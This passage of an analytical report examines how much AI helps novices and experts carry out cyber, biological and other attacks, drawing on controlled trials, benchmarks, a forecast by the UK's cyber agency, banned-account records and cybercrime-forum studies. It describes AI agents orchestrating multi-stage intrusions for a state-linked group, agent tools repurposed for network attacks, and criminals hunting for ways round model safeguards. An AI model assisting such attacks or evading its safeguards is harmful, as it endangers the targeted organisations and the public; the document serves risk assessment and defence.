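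Juelich's interviews are good evidence that AI use had spread further than outsiders thought, but weaker evidence about results, because former members can describe how they used a tool but may not know what would have happened without it. Boko Haram is known as one of the most adaptable armed movements, so other groups may be slower to adopt AI. Vision of Humanity notes that attacks by the faction allied with the Islamic State rose from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025, but many things besides AI could explain the rise. In its reading, AI is making existing kinds of violence more efficient without creating new ones, which is close to what Glazzard and colleagues expected.

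The harder objection to their argument is that groups could choose different weapons once AI makes the alternatives easier. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of capability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation. If so, groups chose familiar weapons partly because the alternatives were too difficult. A long record of simple attacks fits this explanation as well as it fits a real preference for simplicity.

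An invented example shows when Klempner's argument would hold. A group can pursue its aim by a familiar method, which takes 5 days of planning and 5 days of physical work, or by an ambitious one, which takes 400 days of planning and 600 days of physical work.

| | Familiar method | Ambitious method | Ambitious ÷ familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 days | 1,000 days | 100 |
| AI does all the planning | 5 days | 600 days | 120 |

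The ambitious method now takes 400 fewer days, but it compares even less favourably with the familiar one. A group that would be satisfied with either method therefore has no new reason to switch. But the comparison doesn't matter to a group that wants what only the ambitious method can achieve, and saving 400 days could determine whether that group tries at all.

### Why large attacks are rare

The number of groups that want only the ambitious result depends on their motives. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals about why biological attacks almost never happen. They cited difficulty, but they also thought biological weapons were bad for almost any practical aim. An attacker can't control when a virus spreads or whom it reaches, and preparations to protect the attacker's own side would be hard to hide. AI also makes the alternatives easier,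 so Olvera thinks it has not yet changed the choice between them much.

The number of people who already have the means also suggests that motive matters. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. One estimated tens of thousands, while Montague estimated between 40 and 70. Yet Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI attributed to a scientist at a US government laboratory. If the high estimate is right, nearly everyone who could attempt such an attack has chosen not to. If Montague is right, attacks are rare largely because few people are capable of them, and AI that enlarged that group would be more worrying.

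Most terrorist organisations have supporters whom they don't want to harm. Byman and Subrahmanian observe that even the Islamic State has such supporters, and that indiscriminate mass killing could damage its cause. States that sponsor armed groups also have reason to hold back, since they usually want to avoid a direct confrontation with a stronger country. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore worry more about cults and nihilistic individuals who want destruction for its own sake. Aum belonged to this small category, and its long series of failures shows that a group can want to attack for years without being able to.

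AI could also change people's motives. Olvera suggests that large economic shifts could leave more people desperate enough to consider such attacks. According to Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and the Structural Drivers of Political Violence* (2026), the political violence researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage argues that terrorism research has concentrated on how people misuse AI and neglected how AI affects the conditions that lead to violence. In that case, AI could increase the number of attempts without helping anyone carry them out.

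### What automated production would change

So far, AI has mostly reduced the planning work in physical projects. Robots and automated factories could reduce the physical work too. In the example, cutting the 600 days of physical work to 60 would mean the ambitious method took 12 times as long as the familiar one instead of 120 times, provided the familiar method got no faster. Olvera names robotics and automated laboratories among the developments that could lower the competence an attacker needs.

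Industrial robots are already common, but most are in the factories of established manufacturers. *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), counts 4,664,000 in use worldwide in 2024, 9% more than in 2023. More than two-fifths of them were in China, which also installed 54% of the robots added in 2024. China intends to extend this lead. Its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 puts robotics at the centre of the industrial system and directs AI research towards physical uses, according to the IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

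A small company could afford a single robot. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values the world's robot installations at $16.7 billion. If that covers the roughly 546,000 robots installed in 2024, the average is about $31,000 each. But the buyer also needs a building, tools, materials and someone to set up the robot for each product. A car maker can spread those costs over a million identical parts. A village that needs one clinic can't, so it would do better to hire builders.

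Small actors can also hire contract manufacturers, which make goods to their customers' designs. The village could order finished wall panels without owning a factory, and a two-person company could sell a device it has no machines to make. AI makes this easier by helping customers prepare the drawings and specifications a manufacturer needs. For legitimate projects, access to shared factories could therefore help small actors more than it helps companies that already own production lines.

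Harmful projects benefit less, because the manufacturer can see the order and refuse it. Full automation would remove the workers who might notice something wrong, but the factory's owner would still decide which customers to accept and what to check. A state can avoid refusal by owning the factory or compelling a company to produce for it. Cheap robots would therefore help an outsider with a harmful plan most if they became general enough to work in a private workshop, with little setup and no supplier watching.

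## Compare novices and experts in controlled trials

A controlled trial can show how people would have done without a technology. Histories and interviews can't, though they can show who took it up. In a trial, researchers recruit volunteers, randomly choose who may use an AI assistant, give everyone the same tasks and compare the results. The volunteers without AI are the control group. Because the choice is random, the two groups should be alike on average in talent, effort and everything else, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the assistant.

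To compare novices with experts, researchers group volunteers by skill and measure the uplift in each group. This comparison is less reliable because researchers can't assign skill at random. If novices gain more than experts, that may be because they are less skilled, or because they are younger and use chatbots more.

Researchers also have to decide what the control group may use instead of AI. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials. Some limit the control group to basic internet searches, while others let it consult human experts. Because uplift is measured against the control group, figures from trials with different rules aren't directly comparable.

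### What an insignificant result means

By convention, a difference between two groups is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a common biology exercise to ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never done laboratory work. Three of the five who had ChatGPT completed it at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

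That threefold gain could be due to chance. If ChatGPT had no effect and four of the ten employees were going to succeed anyway, dividing the ten at random would still put three or more of those four in the ChatGPT group 26% of the time. The result is therefore not statistically significant, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT was useless, because a trial of ten people could easily miss a real threefold gain.

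The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, if the effect exists. Power rises with the number of participants and falls when almost everybody fails the task. The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. When power is low, the confidence interval is more informative than whether the result is significant, because it gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. An interval from a small loss to a tripling leaves open whether there is a large effect, while one from a 5% loss to a 5% gain nearly rules it out. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting these intervals and sets a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for claims of a new effect.

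Task difficulty also affects which tier seems to gain more. In an invented example, AI quadruples everyone's odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

| Task | Novices' chance without AI → with AI | Experts' chance without AI → with AI | Larger rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% → 50% | 80% → 94% | Novices |
| Hard | 1% → 4% | 20% → 50% | Experts |

In this example, AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by the same factor. In a trial that used only the easy task, novices would gain 30 percentage points and experts 14. If the trial used only the hard task, novices would gain 3 points and experts 30. Experts have little room to improve on the easy task, and novices are too far from succeeding at the hard one for the help to make a visible difference.

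### Trials in ordinary work

The best-known evidence that AI narrows gaps in skill comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support staff at a large US software company as it introduced an assistant that followed each customer chat and suggested replies. Staff got the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The company did not assign the tool at random, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that from a randomised trial, but the study covers far more people than most trials and follows them in their real jobs.

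Staff with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced staff resolved 30% more, while the most skilled worked slightly faster but gave slightly worse replies. Staff with the tool did as well after two months in the job as staff without it did after more than six months. If a top worker used to resolve twice as many issues per hour as a weak one, and the tool raised only the weak worker's output by 30%, the top worker would then resolve about 1.5 times as many.

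Economists have found the same pattern in other kinds of work. It is known as skill-levelling, meaning that a tool helps less skilled people more, which narrows the gap between them and experts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list earlier experiments with professional writing, programming, consulting and a law exam in which the weaker participants accounted for most of the improvement.

Business advice had the opposite effect in Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave an assistant built on GPT-4 to a random selection of 640 entrepreneurs in a five-month experiment. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no clear average effect on revenue or profit. The assistant made businesses that were already doing badly perform nearly 10% worse, but may have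 improved the performance of those doing well by more than 15%. On those figures, a strong business that earned twice as much as a weak one beforehand would earn about 2.6 times as much afterwards.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, has run two trials with experienced programmers. In early 2025, it had 16 developers list 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them time, so people's own reports of how much AI helps are poor evidence.

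METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. The ten who had taken part in the original trial needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits needed 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings are probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so the keenest users stayed away. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that took 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, so the trial missed some of the tasks on which AI saves the most time.

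The METR trials had no novices, so they can't show whether AI narrows or widens the gap between novices and experts in programming. They do show how quickly a finding about experts can go out of date. By early 2026, experts were probably already gaining from AI, despite the 19% slowdown found earlier.

### When the tool supplies the answer

The customer-support tool suggested replies that were nearly ready to send, so a new employee could gain just by accepting them. It seems to have passed on the habits of the most productive staff, because less skilled staff began to write more like them. The best staff already knew most of these answers, but over time they followed the suggestions more closely, which slightly lowered the quality of their work.

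Among the Kenyan entrepreneurs, strong and weak owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but chose to act on different parts of it. The HBS AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most* attributes the strong owners' advantage to knowing how to tell good advice from bad and how to test it. But struggling businesses may also have less money to act on the better suggestions, in which case their owners would fall behind even if they recognised good advice.

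AI therefore tends to narrow the gap between novices and experts when it supplies a usable answer, and to widen it when the user has to choose between answers, check them or adapt them. Novices often need less judgement with software, because they can see at once when a program fails. In a laboratory or a business, a bad suggestion may look as sensible as a good one until weeks later. If this explanation is right, AI should help novices most with digital tasks that have a clear test of success, and less with physical work.

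### Computer attacks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, commissioned the research organisation RAND to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 157 participants were given security exercises between September 2025 and January 2026. Participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. Half could use leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half worked without AI. The exercises formed three attack chains, each covering an operation from start to finish.

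Most of the estimated gains from AI in completing a whole chain were statistically insignificant for both novices and technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues treat this as limited evidence of skill-levelling.

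A larger trial could have given a firmer answer. Suppose 20% of novices complete the easiest chain without AI and 38% complete it with AI. A trial would need about 95 novices in each group for an 80% chance of a significant result, but RAND had only about 78 people in each group, counting all skill levels. Showing that novices gain more than technical participants would take even more people, about 1,650 in total if AI raised the technical participants' rate from 50% to 55%. The technical participants may also have had less room to improve, like the experts on the easy task in the invented example.

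Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These figures are not statistically significant either. If AI helped some slower novices finish who would otherwise have given up, the 2.2 figure understates how much AI sped novices up.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain and less with the later ones. Aguirre and colleagues call the early help onboarding, meaning that the assistant gave people enough basic skill and motivation to continue. By the logic of the risk chain, this help adds few successes as long as a later step still stops nearly everyone. It could still matter if more people start and fewer give up, because more people would then attempt the hard step.

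In April 2026, newer AI made that hard step much easier. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to a publicly available coding agent running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Most of the trial's participants had failed even with chatbots and eight hours. RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves, so this was not a trial with novices, but their instructions required no real knowledge of security and they intervened only when a process got stuck.

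The change from chatbots to agents probably explains much of the difference. In the trial, a person had to understand each answer, act on it and work out what had gone wrong. The agent did all of this itself and got immediate feedback from the computer. For these challenges, the novice's lack of judgement hardly mattered any more.

Experts may still gain more from agents on harder work. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports on a three-day competition with 36 challenges at four levels of difficulty, run by the security training company Hack The Box. Of the 1,078 teams, 120 used AI agents. Across all teams, those with agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as those without. Among elite teams, those with agents completed up to 4.1 times as many, while less skilled teams benefited much less.

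Teams were not randomly assigned to use agents, so the elite teams with agents may simply have been better prepared than those without. Hack The Box also sells training, which gives it a reason to welcome evidence that skill still matters. But its figures are compatible with RAND's, because an agent can bring a beginner up to a fixed standard while helping an expert complete more tasks and harder ones. A test that both pass would show no gap between them, even if the expert had moved further ahead on everything the test left out.

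### Work in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted five tasks that represented parts of the work of making a virus. Each worked alone, without instruction, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. All of them could use the internet, and 77 randomly chosen participants could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

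The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The difference is far from statistically significant, and the confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

Completion rates were so low that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of finishing. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to finish, while subject experts and practised forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The trial gives good evidence that AI did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but it can't rule out that AI doubled the small number who succeeded.

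Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The researchers tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. In the cell-culture task, which involved keeping living cells healthy, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, and they finished about six days earlier. From all five tasks combined, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. As in the RAND trial, AI seems to have helped people make progress more than it helped them finish.

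The participants' difficulties also fit the explanation about judgement. On one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. A trained biologist might have noticed the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to do something with one's hands. Heavy AI users did no better at cell culture than light users.

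In the trial, prior experience of biology made no detectable difference to how much AI helped with cell culture. But no participant had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, so the result is no guide to how much a professional would gain.

### Benchmark scores and real-world risk

A benchmark scores AI models on a fixed set of questions or tasks. In 2025, Götting and colleagues reported that the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on their Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark that covers practical troubleshooting. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites that result and examines how well such scores predict what people can do with AI help. The researchers gave novices biology questions and computer-based tasks, in some cases with up to 13 hours to work on them.

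Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had experts' scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the result doesn't show that a novice with AI would beat an expert with AI. The study was also small. Ten people without scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI, and 47 with technical backgrounds did longer tasks either with or without it.

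Novices in the Zhang and Hong studies had access to many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. The estimated gain was about fourfold for work at a computer and about 1.4-fold for work in a laboratory. Different participants and tasks account for some of the difference, but the most obvious reason is that people in the laboratory had to carry out the work as well as find the answer. Hong and colleagues add that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or when to distrust the reply.

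Grading written plans measures results even less directly. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study for Amazon in which people with a little scientific education wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. Some AI-assisted plans were rated as highly as an expert's instructions, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks.

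Gupta and colleagues measured how much AI helped with making a new plan separately from how much it helped with improving an existing one. To test improvement, they had a group plan without AI on the first day and revise its plans with AI on the second. No group revised without AI, so some of any improvement could come from having another day to think, which would make AI look more helpful than it was. The comparison of new plans doesn't have this problem because it used separate groups with and without AI.

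Even a perfect measure of ability would not measure risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that risk also depends on how often attackers adopt a tool and how much damage they then do. Attackers are more likely to adopt AI if it cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims, needs little expertise or helps them avoid detection. The damage depends on who adopts it, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible and how many new attackers it brings in.

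One of their examples is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. Reported phishing did not rise notably in the year after ChatGPT appeared, although AI writes fluent emails and scores higher on benchmarks for doing so. This suggested to Lukošiūtė and Swanda that writing had not been the limiting step. They also cite the security researcher Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers write unconvincing emails on purpose, because only the most gullible people reply. If Herley is right, a benchmark of persuasive writing measures a quality that these scammers don't want in their emails.

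Benchmarks can also be a better guide than a trial with people. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did with the models' help, because the novices didn't use them effectively. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A chatbot trial can therefore understate what the same person could achieve by handing the whole job to AI, as RAND's participants could have done a few months later. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that developers publish scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together.

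If an AI agent can finish a project on a computer, the score of AI alone is the best indication of what a novice could achieve with it. If the project requires hands-on work, that score is closer to an upper limit, and the trials suggest that novices in 2025 scored far below it.

### Which way the errors point

The trials used older models, so they understate what AI can do now. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that performance in some areas doubles every eight months. At that pace, it would have quadrupled between August 2025, when the newest models in the RAND trial came out, and December 2026. RAND's follow-up shows that the understatement is large for novices working at a computer. Its size in the laboratory is less clear. Newer models probably recommend the wrong materials less often, but a beginner still has to learn to handle cells.

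Refusals had a similar effect in the RAND trial. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. The trial therefore understates what the same people could have done with a model that never refused, but it gives a fair estimate for someone who would face the same refusals. Hong and colleagues had the models' safety filters switched off, so their trial may overstate what an ordinary customer could have got from those models. The overstatement may be small, because about 90% of Zhang's participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the safeguards.

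People's skill with AI also changes. Hong's participants had four hours of training in how to use it. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues thought that someone who had never used AI would gain little at first but might succeed after six months of practice. A trial of beginners with AI will therefore understate how much the same model could help experienced users.

Members of the control group may secretly use AI, which makes the two groups more alike and hides some of the uplift. Four of the 76 people in Hong's control group admitted to using AI occasionally, though leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Researchers can keep graders from knowing who had AI, but the participants themselves will know. Those who have it may work harder because they expect to succeed, which would exaggerate the uplift.

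A control group that already uses AI creates a different problem, because the trial can miss gains that build up over several models. Suppose that each of three new models raises novices' success rate by 30% over the model before it. A trial of each model against the previous one would find a small gain that might not be statistically significant, but together the three models would have raised the success rate by about 120%. One of Paskov's interviewees compared this to boiling a frog, since every step looks harmless when the starting point keeps moving.

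Differences between volunteers and offenders bias the results in both directions. Hong's participants came at fixed hours, could not study at home and stopped after eight weeks. A determined offender could carry on for a year, so the trial probably understates how many such people would eventually succeed. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and no need to hide their work. Suppose AI raised the success rate in the laboratory from 5% to 10%, and only one person in 100 could obtain everything needed without being caught. The overall chance of success would then rise only from 0.05% to 0.1%.

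Each trial also tests only some ways of reaching a goal, and AI that doesn't help with one method may still help with another. A null result for a single method therefore tends to make people underestimate the total uplift, particularly for attackers who can choose the method that AI makes easiest.

These trials largely leave out experts and organised teams. Hong and Zhang recruited novices, Gupta and colleagues excluded people with medium or high skill, and RAND tested nobody at the level of a professional attacker. The little evidence available suggests that the trials therefore miss some large gains. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five researchers tried to reproduce the computer analyses in 20 scientific papers, and AI agents significantly cut the time they needed and helped them get past obstacles. All five also co-wrote the study, which may have made them more eager for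 AI to succeed.

None of these trials compared a company's research department or a government laboratory that used AI with a similar one that did not. Such organisations have specialists who can reject bad suggestions and equipment to test good ones, the conditions under which AI widened the gap in Kenya. In physical projects, the published trials therefore probably understate the gains of well-resourced actors more than those of novices. In work done on a computer, they could just as easily understate novices' gains more, because RAND's results for novices went out of date within months.

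## Check forecasts against records of misuse

Trials recruit volunteers, so they leave out the professional criminals and state hackers who may gain most from AI. These people do appear in records of misuse, such as the accounts that AI companies ban, the incidents that governments investigate and criminals' online conversations. Such records have no control group, so they rarely show how much AI added. They are more useful for checking forecasts, because they can show that someone was wrong about which attackers would gain, and at which tasks.

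### A forecast for three classes of attacker

In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, published a forecast of this kind, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. It covers the following two years and rates how much AI would help three classes of attacker with five kinds of task. The ratings, from lowest to highest, are minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

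| Task | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies that sell to states, organised criminals | Less skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, political hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching a target | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Phishing, other deception and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Making malicious software | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
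| Moving through a network after breaking in | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The least skilled class has the highest rating for the first two tasks, and a higher rating than organised criminals for the third. Yet the NCSC also said that highly capable states are best placed to use AI in advanced operations. Both judgements can be right, because a beginner who gains a lot "from a low base" may still be much less dangerous than an intelligence service.

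The NCSC's forecast isn't entirely consistent about malicious software. In the text, the NCSC expected any limited gains in making such software to go to attackers who were already capable, but its grid shows a moderate gain for novices and a minimal one for organised criminals. A wave of malicious software made by beginners would support the grid and contradict the text.

The NCSC expected states to lead because advanced uses would need expertise, equipment, time, money and good training data, and a highly capable state might own enough malware to train a model on. The agency saw a realistic possibility that these advantages would matter less as better models spread. It was also almost certain that capable criminal groups would sell AI tools to anyone willing to pay.

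### Has anyone automated an advanced attack?

The NCSC updated its forecast in May 2025 in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It judged that fully automated advanced attacks, with no skilled person involved at any stage, were unlikely by 2027. The NCSC ties words such as "unlikely" to ranges of probability, so one such attack would be evidence against the forecast but would not refute it.

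Six months later, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code, its coding agent. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Guru, Moix and Klein write in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) that the agent carried out many stages of the attack itself and decided what to do next. Anthropic's shorter account, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), says that people still stepped in at a few key moments.

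The May forecast still held if taken literally, because people directed the campaign, but they did far less of the work than the forecast's wording suggests. How well the agent performed is disputed. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) cites a rebuttal suggesting that such uses of AI often fail. Frequent failure matters less to an attacker whose agent can move on to the next target with little effort.

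The NCSC's own records also support its forecast that AI would improve existing methods instead of creating new ones. *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the trade association techUK of the agency's November 2026 review, lists 1,831 reported attacks in a year, 80 of them nationally significant. The AI use that the agency observed in real attacks did not make any new class of attack possible, according to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*.

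The speed and scale of attacks have changed more than the methods. The same ITPro article cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that a group linked to China used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days.

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC published advice on ready-made software that uses a team of AI agents to look for weaknesses in a network. Developers built this software for authorised security tests, but attackers adopted it. The Brazilian newspaper O Liberal reports that the agency had seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which had put services out of action or breached systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that attackers often combined the software with open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It also cites a security firm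 that found such software running on 8,105 machines, though some of these may belong to legitimate testers.

These attacks exploit simple weaknesses, such as passwords that nobody changed, so they don't refute a forecast about advanced attacks. The NCSC had also predicted that attacks would become more frequent, and that skilled criminals would adapt security-testing tools and offer them to novices as a service. It was nearly right about how novices would get the tools, but some of the programs are free to download, so a novice may not need a criminal supplier.

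It is harder to tell who gained most from this software. Free software and cheap models make it easier for a beginner to start, but a skilled criminal can run the same programs against more targets and make better use of the results. The number of attacks could rise whichever group gained more.

### What 832 banned accounts show

Guru and colleagues studied individual attackers by examining 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only accounts with enough detail to match the attackers' actions to a standard catalogue of techniques, which gave them 13,873 observations covering every stage of an attack.

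Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together parts for the attacker's threat profile, the AI model's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or possible impact. A risk chain instead multiplies its steps. If each part were marked out of 10, for example, an account with marks of 8, 8 and 0 would get 16 out of 30 by addition and 0 by multiplication. With addition, an attacker who has built something dangerous but not yet used it can still score high, so a high score is not evidence that an attack succeeded.

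The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. For it to explain all of the rise, riskier accounts' chance of entering the sample, relative to that of low-risk accounts, would have had to increase about 2.6-fold. That would be a big change in half a year, so attackers probably started using AI for more dangerous work.

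Their uses of AI also changed modestly. Phishing became 8.6% less common in the second half, while searching for user accounts inside a network the attacker had already entered became 8.9% more common. Most of the 832 still used AI mainly to prepare attacks. About two-thirds had it write malicious software, but only 54 used it to move through a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

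An attacker's skill only weakly predicted the rest of the score. The researchers removed technical sophistication from the score, compared it with what remained, and found a correlation of 0.28. Differences in skill therefore account for roughly 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the other parts of the score. Anthropic also reports that the most skilled attackers used only a few more techniques than the least skilled, averaging about 20 compared with 16.

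Within this sample, then, a beginner could be almost as worrying as an expert. The link between skill and danger may be stronger among attackers in general, because Anthropic is more likely to investigate someone who is obviously skilled or doing something obviously dangerous. The sample therefore leaves out many unskilled people whose projects pose little risk.

The group behind the November 2025 campaign received the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts did. Guru and colleagues think orchestration set it apart, meaning that the group set up its AI agent to carry out one stage of the attack after another without waiting for instructions. They expect orchestration to be the best sign of a dangerous attacker in future, as more people use AI for the individual techniques.

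This conclusion depends heavily on one case. The catalogue of techniques has no entry for orchestration, so the researchers could not count it across all 832 accounts and test how well it predicts risk. If they are right, the people who could build an orchestration system gained most at first. That advantage did not last long, since attackers were using ready-made versions against British organisations about a year later.

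The sample also leaves out anyone who used another company's model, ran an open-weight model privately or escaped detection. Those people probably include some of the most capable attackers, especially those who work for states. Attackers who use no AI are missing too, so the study can't show whether attackers who use AI do more damage than those who don't.

### What criminals tell each other

Hughes and colleagues studied a very different group of people and got very different results. Their study, which first appeared in March 2026, draws on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 discussions that mentioned AI and began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025. Two researchers read and classified about 3,200 of these, and one of them read more than 20,000 others.

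Beginners on the forums got little out of AI coding tools and mostly kept using ready-made programs that other members sold or gave away. People who could already program found AI more useful, chiefly for looking things up and fixing errors faster, and much of the use they described was for their ordinary jobs or hobbies. Several warned that a user who can't read code won't know which part has gone wrong, or even what to ask, so beginners here lacked the same judgement that novices lacked in some of the trials.

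Sellers also advertised chatbots made for crime, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners succeeded with them. People who claimed to have built one well-known product admitted it was only an unrestricted version of ChatGPT. Safeguards on mainstream models seemed to have some effect. By late 2024, members were complaining that ways around these safeguards were hard to find and usually stopped working within days.

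AI had spread furthest in schemes that already depended on automation and tiny profits, such as junk websites, social media bots and some romance scams. It let people produce more material, but their competitors could do the same, and the return on each attempt fell. Some scammers complained that potential victims now preferred to talk to chatbots.

Hughes and colleagues explain these results by arguing that programming had stopped being the main obstacle in most cybercrime long before ChatGPT, because criminals could buy or copy the code they needed. Running the business, avoiding detection and collecting the money were harder. An assistant that writes code therefore removes a step that was already fairly easy.

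A later sample runs to July 2026. By then AI coding had become normal on the forums, but beginners still complained that they needed expertise to get anything useful from it. Members often announced that they had finished a program with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

Records from open forums are also incomplete. States and established gangs don't plan operations there, and Hughes and colleagues could not see invitation-only groups or private messages. People who have found a profitable use for AI also have a reason to keep quiet. The researchers reply that successful methods normally produce a visible trade in guides, tools and services, and they found very little of it. But that trade may never appear if an ordinary subscription already provides what people need. In one small example from the study, when members asked for bots that could browse online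 marketplaces, others told them to use the mainstream companies' agents.

Collier, one of the three researchers, sees a more immediate danger in the poorly secured AI systems that companies and the public are adopting. Criminals could attack these systems with little effort or skill, Collier warns in a summary from the University of Edinburgh. Novices could then become more successful without getting better at hacking.

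### Why the two studies can both be right

The two studies' conclusions differ largely because the researchers studied different groups. Anthropic's researchers conclude that attackers no longer need much skill to be dangerous, while the forum researchers conclude that AI mostly helps people who are already skilled.

Suppose that 100,000 people take part in cybercrime forums and 1% of them learn to use AI agents well. Someone who reads the forums will correctly report that AI has changed little for 99% of members. The companies whose agents the other 1,000 use will correctly report hundreds of dangerous accounts, many belonging to people with modest skills. Each report would be a poor guide to the group it doesn't cover.

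Hughes and colleagues ran into this problem when they had an AI model pick out threads about AI-assisted coding, which was one of their ways of choosing what to read. These threads were longer and more detailed than randomly selected ones, but on their own they made a fairly small activity look typical. Everyone in Anthropic's sample used AI for attacks, so that sample can't show how typical such people are either.

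The dates also differ. Most of the forum discussions took place before 2026, while the riskier half of Anthropic's period ran until March 2026. The timing can't be the whole explanation, because the later forum sample showed a similar pattern. But that sample ended in July, and the NCSC noticed the rise in automated attacks from September.

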